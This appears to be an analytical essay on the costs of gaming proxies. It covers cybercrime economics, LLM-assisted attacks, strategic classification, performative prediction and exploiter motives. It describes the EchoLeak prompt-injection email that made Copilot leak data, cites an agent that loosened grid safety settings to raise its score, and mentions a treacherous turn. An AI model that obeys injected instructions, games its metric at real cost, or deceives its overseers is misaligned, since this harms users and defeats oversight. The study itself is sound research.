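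Text that takes control of an AI system is already a practical problem. Such a system treats anything that reads like an instruction as a sign of what its user wants, and an outsider can satisfy that proxy by writing instructions of their own. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), describes the EchoLeak exploit against Microsoft Copilot, in which an email containing suitable instructions could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The survey also cites attacks that adapted to eight different defences and got past them about half the time. A 50% failure rate would soon stop a burglar who was caught at each failure, but an attacker who sends millions of emails can accept it as the loss of half their revenue.

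Fooling a model, like stealing passwords, doesn't necessarily make an attacker money. The attacker's costs also depend on the method. For example, poisoning a model's training data costs more when the attacker has to plant more documents.

### A small profit can go with a large loss

The break-even point limits which attacks a profit-seeker will attempt, but not the damage they do, because the attacker has no financial reason to count the victims' losses. The earlier exploit, which costs $50,000 and earns $0.50 a victim, breaks even at 100,000 victims. If each of them spends $20 worth of time and money on repairs, they lose $2 million in total, 40 times what the attacker takes in.

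Real ratios can be larger. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reports that one botnet, a network of infected computers under criminal control, sent a third of the spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. That spending was aimed at all spam, not just one botnet's, but if all spam had earned money at the same rate, the total would still have been only about $8 million. Herley cites a study that puts the revenue of all spammers higher, at tens of millions of dollars a year. Even at the top of that range, preventing spam probably cost more than ten times what spammers earned.

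MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) describes a similar case, the Grum botnet, which earned nearly $3 million a year and sent nearly a fifth of the world's spam. The article puts the cost of spam at $20 billion a year, though such totals are rough.

Anderson and colleagues explain the gap by separating what criminals receive from three kinds of cost to society. Direct losses fall on the victims and include the stolen money and the time it takes to recover an account. Indirect losses arise because the crime exists. For example, banks lose the chance to deal by email with customers who have learned to distrust it. Defence costs cover filters, antivirus software, police work and the important messages that spam filters delete by mistake. For the newer computer crimes, the indirect and defence costs may be about ten times what the criminals earn.

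The same categories apply to a rigged leaderboard. Its direct victims are the buyers who chose a worse chatbot. Other buyers lose a source of information they had trusted, honest sellers lose the benefit of a good ranking, and the operator has to pay to check voters.

Defenders cause part of this damage themselves. Anderson and colleagues think societies spend too much on protection in advance and too little on catching the few gangs responsible for many of the incidents. Their follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found that about half of all property crime had moved online but kept to the earlier advice, in a passage Schneier quotes in *The Cost of Cybercrime*. A principal who overreacts to gaming adds to the damage even if the exploiter becomes no more capable. Spam takes no great skill, so large losses need not mean that the exploiter is highly capable.

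### When the work no longer needs people

Florêncio and Herley's example of the dog's name depends on how hard the name is to find out. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, concludes more generally that attacks requiring effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of users. As long as people supplied that effort, an attacker had to choose between studying a few victims closely and treating millions alike. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove the need to choose.

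Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on about half a million emails of 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data searched them for $1.50. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were real. Cheap language models did the same search for $60 to $100 and found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the items they flagged were real. If weeding out false alarms costs nothing, the language model search is more profitable whenever a password is worth more than about 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the totals, because people now send passwords by email far less often.

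In the next test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, received all of each employee's emails and had to describe everyone the employee was writing to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague, although no single email said so. Only this model could do it reliably, and processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee. That is far less than a human investigator would charge, but a lot to pay for one candidate for blackmail.

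Models also reduce the cost of finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave a later Claude model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws; 19 were real, and three of those were severe. This cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. An attacker who hit every user of an extension would need to earn at least 9 cents from each to recover the $90. The $90 excludes the work of the researchers, who checked every report by hand because the model could not yet build and test working exploits. They concluded that the attack was still too expensive to be worthwhile.

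Rare victims can be expensive to find even when checking each candidate is cheap. In another experiment, a model searched a million images from the web for private financial information at about one cent per image. It flagged 210, but only 12 contained what the researchers were looking for. The search cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful image.

But the price per task has fallen quickly. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the password test, was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the same work probably costs less now. Criminals can also tolerate unreliable models more easily than most businesses can. If a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the takings.

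The extra damage from cheaper exploits depends on how many small targets there are. Suppose that ten times as many programs have at least 1,000 users as have at least 10,000, and that the same pattern holds at every size. Programs with 1,000 to 10,000 users then have as many users in total as programs with 10,000 to 100,000. If an attacker earns $0.50 a victim, a fall in development costs from $50,000 to $5,000 makes the larger programs worth attacking. A further fall to $500 adds the smaller ones, with an equal number of users. Under this assumption, each tenfold improvement in the attacker's efficiency exposes the same number of additional users, so damage grows with capability, but slowly. It could grow faster if the smaller programs are easier to break into, which is likely, since hardly anyone has checked them.

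Personal attention from a model lets an attacker demand more from each victim, as well as attack more people. Ransomware that only encrypts files gives a victim who has kept copies little reason to pay. Attackers using newer kinds also threaten to publish the files, but they choose the material crudely and often threaten to release gigabytes at once. A model that reads the victim's messages may find what the victim would pay most to keep private.

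### Exploiters who do not want money

The calculation assumes an exploiter who weighs financial gains against expenses. Carlini and colleagues list several kinds who do not, or who value something other than money. Curiosity motivated the creator of the Morris worm, one of the first programs to spread itself across the internet. To make a political point, hackers in 1996 altered the United States Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Others steal trade secrets, disrupt a service or attack another country's infrastructure on behalf of a state.

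For many attackers who aren't seeking profit, breaking in is the whole aim, so the difficulty of turning access into money doesn't protect their victims. Herley mentions the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then erased his devices. Honan lost no money and the attackers gained none. The most extreme mismatch in Anderson and colleagues' paper comes from attackers who were not seeking profit either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost at most $500,000 to carry out, and by 2008 the United States had spent an estimated $3 trillion or more on defence and on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of that was the victim's response, and the attackers could hardly have controlled its size.

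People may have similar motives for gaming AI proxies. A government might want a chatbot to repeat its version of a war, or an activist might want to make a company's product ranking look ridiculous. Such an exploiter stops when the budget runs out, whether or not the attack makes money. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a language model made a $500 transfer through a bank's website for about $3. (The researchers used their own access, and the bank's second security check would have stopped a real thief.) At $3 per target, a $10,000 budget covers more than 3,000 targets, compared with 100 if the exploiter pays people $100 to deal with each one.

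## How much can gaming cost in formal models of classification and prediction?

Break-even calculations assume a fixed defence and estimate what an attacker will do. But a principal who expects people to game a proxy can also change the rule. In models of strategic classification, the principal chooses a rule and the people it judges respond to it. These models show how the principal's loss changes as gaming becomes easier.

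### The Jury and the Contestant

The number of books in a family's home predicts how well the children do at school, so a school could in theory use it to choose pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy books nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players: the Jury, which is the principal, and the Contestant, whom the Jury has to judge.

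The Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. The Contestant has true features x and knows the rule. He may present different features, Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)), and the Jury applies its rule to whatever he presents. The right answer, h(x), depends only on his true features. The payoffs are

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))], \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))]$$

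The Jury wants correct decisions, while the Contestant wants to be accepted at low cost, whether or not the decision is correct. He plays his best response, the action with the highest payoff given the announced rule. Acceptance instead of rejection raises his payoff from −1 to +1, so he changes his features only if he can get accepted at a cost below 2.

The strategic maximum is the highest share of correct decisions that any rule can achieve when the Contestant knows the rule and best-responds to it. Hardt and colleagues assume the rule is public because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

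### A cutoff on a single score

Suppose an employer sees one score for each applicant. True scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applicants at 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection 0. Let r be the most an applicant can profitably raise a score, so that raising it by r costs 1.

With r = 0.2 and a cutoff of 0.5, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 fakes a passing score, so the employer is wrong about 20% of applicants. If the employer raises the cutoff to 0.7, only people above 0.5 can reach it at a profit, and the errors disappear, but qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to fake their scores to pass.

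Raising the cutoff works only until it reaches the highest possible score. If that score is 1, the cutoff reaches it at r = 0.5. At r = 0.8, even a cutoff of 1 lets in everyone above 0.2, and 30% of the decisions are wrong.

| Distance r | Errors if the cutoff stays at 0.5 | Most accurate cutoff | Errors with that cutoff | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.10 |
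| 0.2 | 20% | 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.0 | 30% | 0.31 |
| 1.0 or more | 50% | none helps | 50% | 0 if the employer ignores the score |

The distance r measures the applicants' capability. A forger who halves the price of a fake score doubles r. In this example, the damage grows unevenly with capability. Up to r = 0.5, gaming causes no errors if the employer adjusts the cutoff. Between 0.5 and 1, each increase of 0.1 adds 10 percentage points of error. Beyond 1, more capability does no further harm.

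These figures assume that the employer treats everyone with the same score alike, but a lottery can reduce the error. At r = 0.8, the employer could accept 62.5% of the people who present a score of 1 and nobody else. Applicants who would move 0.8 for certain acceptance will move only 0.5 for a 62.5% chance of it, so unqualified applicants no longer try to reach 1. The only remaining errors are the qualified people who lose the lottery, and the error falls from 30% of all applicants to 18.75%. As the effort needed for gaming falls to zero, though, qualified and unqualified applicants can all obtain the same result under any rule, and the error returns to 50%.

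### Why the loss has a ceiling

The error rate stops at 50%, however well applicants fake their scores, because the employer can ignore the scores and accept every applicant, which is wrong for half of them. In general, the ceiling is the share of the rarer group. If one applicant in ten were qualified, an employer who rejected everyone would be wrong about 10% of them, while one who kept a cutoff that anybody could reach would accept everyone and be wrong about 90%. The ceiling therefore protects only a principal who notices the gaming and stops using the metric.

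The principal also has to be able to do without the metric. An email provider that can't trust its spam filter could block every message, but its customers would leave. The most such a principal can lose to gaming is the value of the metric, which may be most of the business.

The ceiling also holds only if gaming changes nothing but the measurement. Faking a score doesn't change how good an employee the applicant would be, so an employer who stops looking at scores is back where it would have been without them. But in Marklund and colleagues' example, the grid-maintenance agent loosened real safety settings to improve its score, and the grid would stay vulnerable even if everyone stopped using the score.

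### What honest applicants pay

The Jury measures success by accuracy, which leaves out the costs to qualified people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could gain acceptance. The last column of the table gives the social burden.

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one a principal would use if nobody gamed also has a higher social burden. The principal's options therefore range from the naive cutoff, which imposes the least burden, to the most accurate one, which imposes the most. With r = 0.2, a cutoff of 0.6 gives a 10% error rate and a burden of 0.05. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 eliminates the errors but quadruples the burden to 0.20. A principal who cares about applicants might well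 choose 0.6.

They also give a practical reason for raising a cutoff gradually, which is that people need time to learn how to game a new rule. For example, self-published romance authors taught one another how to game Amazon's recommendations in private chat groups. A principal who assumes perfect gaming from the start burdens honest people to guard against gaming that has hardly begun.

The burden can differ between groups. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same true scores as the first but twice the cost of moving. With the cutoff at 0.7, its average burden is 0.40 instead of 0.20. Its members can profitably move only 0.1, so the employer rejects those with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6, who are a fifth of the group's qualified applicants. The employer therefore misclassifies 10% of the second group with the same cutoff that produced no errors in the first.

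Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If a lender raises its threshold to guard against gaming, the gap between the two groups' costs of reaching it grows. The scores and repayments are real, but the paper assumes a fixed cost per point gained, and the size of the gap depends on that cost.

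### When the best rule is hard to find

The employer in the example knows the cost of gaming and considers only one number. Hardt and colleagues study how close a Jury can get to the strategic maximum when it has many features to consider and only a sample of honest, correctly labelled cases.

The answer depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form

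$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

Here the cost of moving from x to y is the price of y minus a credit for what the person already has. A family that wants to go from 50 books to 100 pays for the additional 50. With such costs, anyone who can move to one accepted set of features can move to any other set with the same or a lower price at no greater cost. The Jury therefore loses nothing by accepting every set of features above a certain price, so it only has to choose that price. Given enough examples, the paper's algorithm efficiently finds a price that comes as close to the strategic maximum as the Jury likes. It works even when the true rule h is too complicated for any computer to learn in a reasonable time.

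An algorithm can meet this guarantee and still make many mistakes. The best rule sorts people only by how hard their features would be to fake, so if hard-to-fake features are a poor sign of merit, the strategic maximum is low.

For other kinds of cost function, Hardt and colleagues prove that even estimating the strategic maximum very precisely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This holds even if the Jury knows the right answer for every member of the population and the cost function behaves like an ordinary distance. In the cases they construct for the proof, rejecting everyone is nearly the best rule, and finding out whether a slightly better one exists is as hard as solving a logic problem known to be NP-hard. The result leaves open whether a Jury could efficiently find a rule that is roughly as good as the best one.

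Hardt and colleagues also tested the separable method on 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of places. They chose 15 features and guessed roughly how much a spammer would lose by changing each. Spammers lose a lot by dropping a web address, because it is often the point of the message, but almost nothing by adding words. The researchers calculated the spammers' reactions rather than observing them, and compared their classifier with a standard one that ignores gaming. Although they deliberately gave their classifier inaccurate estimates of the spammers' losses, it was more accurate than the standard one even when the spammers gamed only a little. A mixture of the two classifiers often gave the best balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

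Some later work drops the assumption that the principal knows the costs. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017), the principal never sees people's true features or their costs, which may differ from person to person. It sees only the features people present and, afterwards, whether they were qualified. In the model, only unqualified people game the rule, much as spammers disguise their email while ordinary senders do not. For a broad family of costs, the principal's average loss over time still approaches the loss it would have had under the best single rule, given how people would have responded to that rule.

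*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) lets people want different outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, some workers without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test. The model also covers opponents who only want the principal to be wrong. With separable costs, the number of examples the principal needs stays small for any mixture of these preferences and any class of rules. This limits the error from having too little data, but not the error from gaming.

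### Learning one applicant at a time

When a principal learns while making decisions, each new rule changes the behaviour it learns from. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, count the mistakes this causes. Applicants arrive one by one, and each can change their features in a limited number of ways. The principal publishes a rule, sees the features the applicant presents, makes a decision and then learns the correct one. It starts with N candidate rules, one of which would never make a mistake.

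If nobody gamed, the principal could follow the majority of the candidate rules that had not yet failed. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules, so with 100 candidates the principal would make at most six mistakes. With gaming, this method can be wrong every time. Suppose each of the 100 rules accepts a different disguise and rejects everything else, and a qualified applicant can adopt any of the 100 disguises. Only one rule accepts each disguise, so the majority rejects them all, and the applicant adopts none and is rejected. But under any single rule, the applicant would have adopted the disguise that rule accepts and been accepted. The mistake therefore eliminates no rule, and the same thing can happen with the next applicant.

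Ahmadi and colleagues repair the method by counting votes in favour of acceptance. If applicants have at most k disguises, the principal accepts whatever at least one in k + 2 of the remaining rules would accept. Every mistake then eliminates at least that share of the rules, and the total number of mistakes is at most

$$(k + 2)\ln N$$

With 100 rules and 100 disguises, this comes to 469 mistakes, compared with six when nobody games. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than k − 1 mistakes, which is 99 here. In the worst case, the principal's mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the number of disguises, which is another measure of the exploiters' capability. But the total has a fixed limit, so a principal who judges a million people makes hardly any mistakes per person.

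That reassurance depends on a perfect rule existing. If even the best rule makes some mistakes, a principal that doesn't randomise may make k times as many. For example, if the best rule misjudged one applicant in 100 and applicants had 20 disguises, the principal could misjudge 20 in 100. Ignoring the features no longer limits the errors, because in this model an adversary chooses who applies next and can send only qualified people to a principal that rejects everyone. A principal that tossed a coin would still be right about half the time.

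Randomness helps more if the principal draws a rule at random and announces it before the applicant responds. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule then grows more slowly than the number of applicants, without the multiplication by k. If applicants know only the odds of each rule when they choose a disguise, the multiplication by k returns. One method Ahmadi and colleagues use is to accept everybody at random moments, so that nobody has a reason to use a disguise then and the principal sees the applicants' true features.

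*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies features that people can change by any amount, such as income or debt. It assumes that a clear gap separates the qualified from the unqualified and that the principal knows the cost of changing features. Under these assumptions, its algorithms make a finite number of mistakes and provoke a finite number of manipulations, whereas an earlier method could provoke manipulation forever. On data from a lending platform and on artificial data, the best of its algorithms generally made fewer mistakes and provoked fewer manipulations than the others.

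### Predictions that change what they predict

Gaming is one of several ways a decision rule can make the data behind it unrepresentative. A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even though the customer has gamed nothing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that influence the outcomes they predict performative, and treats strategic classification as a special case. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that strategic classification derives people's reactions from what they want, while performative prediction only assumes that the reactions change smoothly with the model.

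Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the population of cases that results when the principal uses the model. The population's reaction has sensitivity ε if changing the settings by any distance shifts the population by at most ε times that distance. The shift is the average distance cases would have to move to turn one population into the other.

Most organisations respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the cases that the last one produced:

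$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\; \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case Z. Retraining settles if it reaches a model that fits the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable model. They prove that retraining always reaches one if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where γ is the least curvature of the loss and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

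In the simulation of credit scoring, applicants shift each feature they can change by exactly ε times the weight the model gives it. Here ε represents the exploiters' capability, meaning how easily they can change their features, so the theorem guarantees that retraining catches up with them only while ε is below the threshold γ/β. The principal can raise this threshold by adding a penalty for large weights, which makes the loss more curved, but the threshold never exceeds 1. Like the spam and credit-score tests, this simulation starts from real records and calculates the gaming from an assumed cost.

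A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss comes with a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the model forecasts a chance of heads of 0.5 + θX. The actual chance is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)X. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the best has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, a model fitted before its forecasts affect the coin would have θ = 0.2, and retraining would move it to 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards the stable value of 0.25. The best value is 0.33, which overstates the coin's actual bias but has a lower loss because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Loss is therefore a limited measure of damage, since a bank could reduce its prediction errors by setting interest rates that make its forecasts of default come true.

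In general, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the greatest rate at which the loss changes with the data. So if people react weakly to the model, a principal who keeps retraining ends up close to the best model.

The employer's cutoff shows the same gap, although the theorem doesn't cover it, because a count of errors is not a smooth loss. Suppose r = 0.2, the cutoff starts at 0.5, and the employer later finds out who was qualified, including the people it rejected. The applicants from 0.3 to 0.5 all present exactly 0.5, and practically none of them is qualified, so the employer moves the cutoff slightly above 0.5. The next applicants bunch at the new cutoff, and the employer raises it again. At 0.6 the bunch consists of people from 0.4 to 0.6, half of them qualified, so the employer has no further reason to raise the cutoff. It stops with 10%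 errors, although a cutoff of 0.7 would have produced none. The employer has to anticipate the gaming to reach 0.7, because its own data give it no reason to go past 0.6.

When the sensitivity is at or above γ/β, retraining may or may not settle. Suppose the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. A principal that predicts 1 sees 0, retrains to predict 0, sees 1, and keeps alternating. Its squared error is 1 every time, the largest possible, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25. As with the cutoff that stayed at 0.5, most of the damage comes from how the principal responds.

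Later work has extended the retraining results. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes extensions to several competing principals, effects that build up over time, and people who lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes. It also covers generative models that learn from their own output, where retraining settles if generated material is a small enough share of the data. All these results need some limit on how much the model can change the data.

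*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes that limit for algorithms designed to minimise regret, the loss beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Its main result is that they reach stability unconditionally. No single prediction is stable in the example that alternates between 0 and 1, so the stable solution there is presumably a mixture of predictions. A principal that switched at random between predictions just above and just below 0.5 would see each outcome half the time, and 0.5 would be the best fixed prediction for those outcomes. Its loss would be about 0.25, as good as the best constant prediction.

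## Does an agent that games a metric want its owner to lose?

An applicant who fakes a test score wants the job. If he turns out to be good at it, the employer loses nothing and he is no worse off. A zero-sum opponent gains only when the employer loses, so he would fake the score to make the employer hire a bad worker, and he would fail if the employer were unharmed.

The motive determines which exploit an agent picks. Suppose three are within reach:

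| Exploit | Gain to the exploiter | Harm to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 100 |

The hostile agent picks C, which does the most harm. The self-interested agent picks A, which gives it the highest payoff. The principal then loses only 2, far less than under B or C.

Now suppose both agents become more capable and can use a fourth exploit, D, with a gain of 40 and a harm of 90. The self-interested agent switches to D. The harm he does rises from 2 to 90, although he is no more hostile to the principal than before. The hostile agent stays with C, so the two now do almost equal harm.

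If D had given the self-interested agent a gain of 40 and done a harm of 1, more capability would have made that agent less harmful. New options can never reduce the harm a hostile agent does, but their effect on a self-interested agent depends on whether exploits with larger gains also tend to do more harm. Suppose gain and harm both follow normal distributions across the available exploits, with correlation ρ. With 10,000 exploits to choose from, a hostile agent finds one about 3.9 standard deviations more harmful than average. The harm from the exploit with the largest gain is expected to be only ρ times as far above average, which is about 1.2 standard deviations if ρ = 0.3. If ρ = 0, the self-interested agent does average harm however many exploits he finds.

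### How models of the opponent changed

Early research on classifiers under attack mostly used zero-sum games, in which the attacker wants to maximise the learner's loss, according to *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). One such classifier uses only the average and spread of each class, and minimises the highest error rate that any data with those averages and spreads could cause. Its guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, but it also guards against attacks that no attacker would have reason to make.

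Some models of spam had already dropped the assumption that the adversary wants the owner to lose. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets up a game in which a spammer earns 20 for each spam email that gets through and pays 1 for each word he adds to disguise it. The filter loses only 1 when it lets a spam email through, but 10, 100 or 1,000 when it blocks a legitimate one. A zero-sum opponent would therefore concentrate on getting legitimate email blocked, but this spammer gains nothing from that. He also limits his edits so that the email still sells his product.

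Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When a simulated spammer added innocent words, it missed all 481. A filter that allowed for the spammer's best response missed 93 and blocked no legitimate emails, whereas the standard filter had blocked two. The spammer's editing helped this filter because he would have disguised any spam that looked like spam, so an email with suspicious words and no disguise was probably legitimate.

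When the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The words the spammer added became signs of spam, so he dropped them, and they then looked legitimate to the filter again.

Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) studies opponents who move at the same time as the learner and whose interests conflict with the learner's but are not exactly opposed to them. Their 2011 paper uses a Stackelberg game, in which a spam filter commits first and email senders then respond. Hardt and colleagues later used the same order of moves for their Jury and Contestant. In the self-interested version of the 2011 game, senders lose whenever the filter gives their email a high spam score, whether or not it is spam. In the worst-case version, the senders gain whatever the filter loses.

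They trained both versions on small samples of old email from four real collections and tested them on later email, so the tests included whatever real spammers had changed. Where the two differed significantly, the version that assumed self-interested spammers did better 48 times and worse 9 times. The worst-case version still beat a standard classifier that ignored spammers' reactions, by 50 to 8. Assuming the worst about spammers worked better than assuming no opponent, but worse than a rough guess at what spammers want.

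Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, extended the range to people who want the principal to succeed. One of their formulas covers all three motives. A person with features x presents the features

$$\Delta(x, z) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbf{1}\{h(x') = z\} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(x, x')$$

where h is the principal's rule, c is the cost of the change, and z is the decision the person wants. The bracketed term is 1 if the person gets that decision and 0 otherwise. For a self-interested applicant, z is always acceptance. For a hostile one, it is whichever decision is wrong, and for a cooperative one, such as a shopper who wants good recommendations, it is whichever is right.

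The motive makes a large difference to the employer in the previous section, whose applicants are qualified from 0.5 upwards and can profitably move a score by 0.2. Against self-interested applicants, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 removed every error. If the applicants are hostile, the qualified ones lower their scores to get rejected. At a cutoff of 0.5, the employer then makes the wrong decision about everyone between 0.3 and 0.7, an error rate of 40%. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 stops the unqualified, but qualified people up to 0.9 can now get rejected, so the error rate stays at 40%. Every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 gives this same rate, and all others do worse.

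Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned if some rule makes no more mistakes on the altered features than the best rule would make on the unaltered ones. By this definition, even the self-interested applicants are aligned with the employer, because the cutoff of 0.7 makes no mistakes. The definition doesn't count the burden on qualified applicants of reaching that cutoff. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter test, which also requires that the people judged benefit when the institution starts to anticipate their behaviour. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 fails that test because it leaves some applicants worse off and none better off.

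*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) held the opponents' power constant and varied only what they wanted. The paper tested a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories and was trained to withstand slight alterations made to fool it. It classified 79.8% of unaltered photographs correctly. A hostile opponent, who gains from any wrong label, cut this to 45.5%. Opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each category cut it to an average of 69.9%, and those with three acceptable wrong labels cut it to an average of 58.5%. The hostile opponent reduced accuracy by more than three times as much as the single-label opponents did on average.

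Preparing for the worst also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, 93.1% of which an ordinary classifier got right. Training against the opponent's likely aims generally kept more of that accuracy, but a principal who guesses the aims wrongly is less well protected. An opponent's motives can also be hard to infer from results. Hostile attacks mostly swapped a label for a similar one, such as cat for dog, so they had much the same effect as attacks by an opponent who wanted only swaps of that kind.

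### Does an exploiter need the metric to survive?

An exploiter who profits from a metric loses that income if the principal drops it. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, the firm Lincoln Electric once paid typists a bonus for each keystroke, and typists apparently pressed the same key over and over during their lunch breaks. A typist who claimed a million keystrokes a day would have ended the bonus. In Manheim's electricity market example, a company that times its maintenance to move prices also profits only as long as the market keeps its pricing rule. If exploiters think this way, they will keep the damage below the level at which the principal drops the metric.

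The earlier table can show when this restraint benefits the exploiter. Suppose the principal tolerates exploit A but abandons the metric after a single use of D. The exploiter can take 10 a month from A or 40 once from D. If the metric has a probability q of disappearing each month for some other reason, A brings in 10/q on average, which is more than 40 if q is below 25%. At q = 5%, A earns the exploiter 200 on average and does 40 of harm, less than half the harm of D. At q = 1%, A lasts 100 months on average and does 200 of harm. A principal may tolerate this if the metric is worth more than 2 a month, but the harm from A can add up to more than the harm from one use of D.

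Many exploiters have no future income to protect. A thief who has emptied an account no longer needs the bank's password system, and an applicant who needs one job doesn't care if the employer scraps the test afterwards. When many people exploit the same metric, as spammers do, each one's restraint mostly benefits the others. An AI system that planned a treacherous turn would need its overseers to trust their tests only until it stopped behaving well.

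A more capable exploiter also has less reason for restraint, because the principal will probably replace the abandoned metric and he can break the new one sooner. If he needs g months to break each replacement, using D every time earns him 40/(1 + g) a month, compared with 10 from A, so D is better for him when g is less than 3. If he needs one month, he earns 20 a month, and the principal's losses rise from 2 a month to 45.

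An agent that protects a metric may still be hostile to its owner. A corrupted metric does damage only while someone uses it, so a hostile agent may also want the owner to keep trusting it.

### Competition for the same resources

Garrabrant's point in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that goals drawing on common resources are opposed gives a reason to expect gain and harm to go together, though he doesn't prove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result, and their model contains no opponent at all. A human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of them. The robot has no other goal. The human can end up arbitrarily badly off under these conditions:

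- The proxy omits at least one attribute that the human values, and it never changes.
- All attributes draw on one shared limit, so raising any of them uses up some of it and lowering any of them frees some.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible worlds at or above that level form a compact set.)
- An omitted attribute can fall low enough. For every level of utility, however bad, some floor is low enough for the robot to push the human down to that level.
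- The robot keeps optimising until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

They also prove a converse, that if the third condition fails, the robot can optimise at least one proxy forever while the human's utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

A case with two attributes illustrates the conditions. Let x be the measured attribute and y the omitted one, with x + y at most 10, and let the human's utility be $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, which is close to 0 when x and y are both large. The robot tries only to raise x.

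| Measured attribute x | Omitted attribute y | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 12 | −2 | −7.4 |
| 15 | −5 | −148 |

At first the robot helps, because x was scarce. Beyond the second row, each extra unit of x is worth less to the human than the unit of y it displaces, and the loss soon becomes enormous. If y cannot fall below 0, the robot has to stop at −1.0, which is worse than the starting point but far less severe than the loss without that limit.

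Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a more realistic example, a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. True utility rose, levelled off and then fell, as it did with every other pair of attributes used as the proxy.

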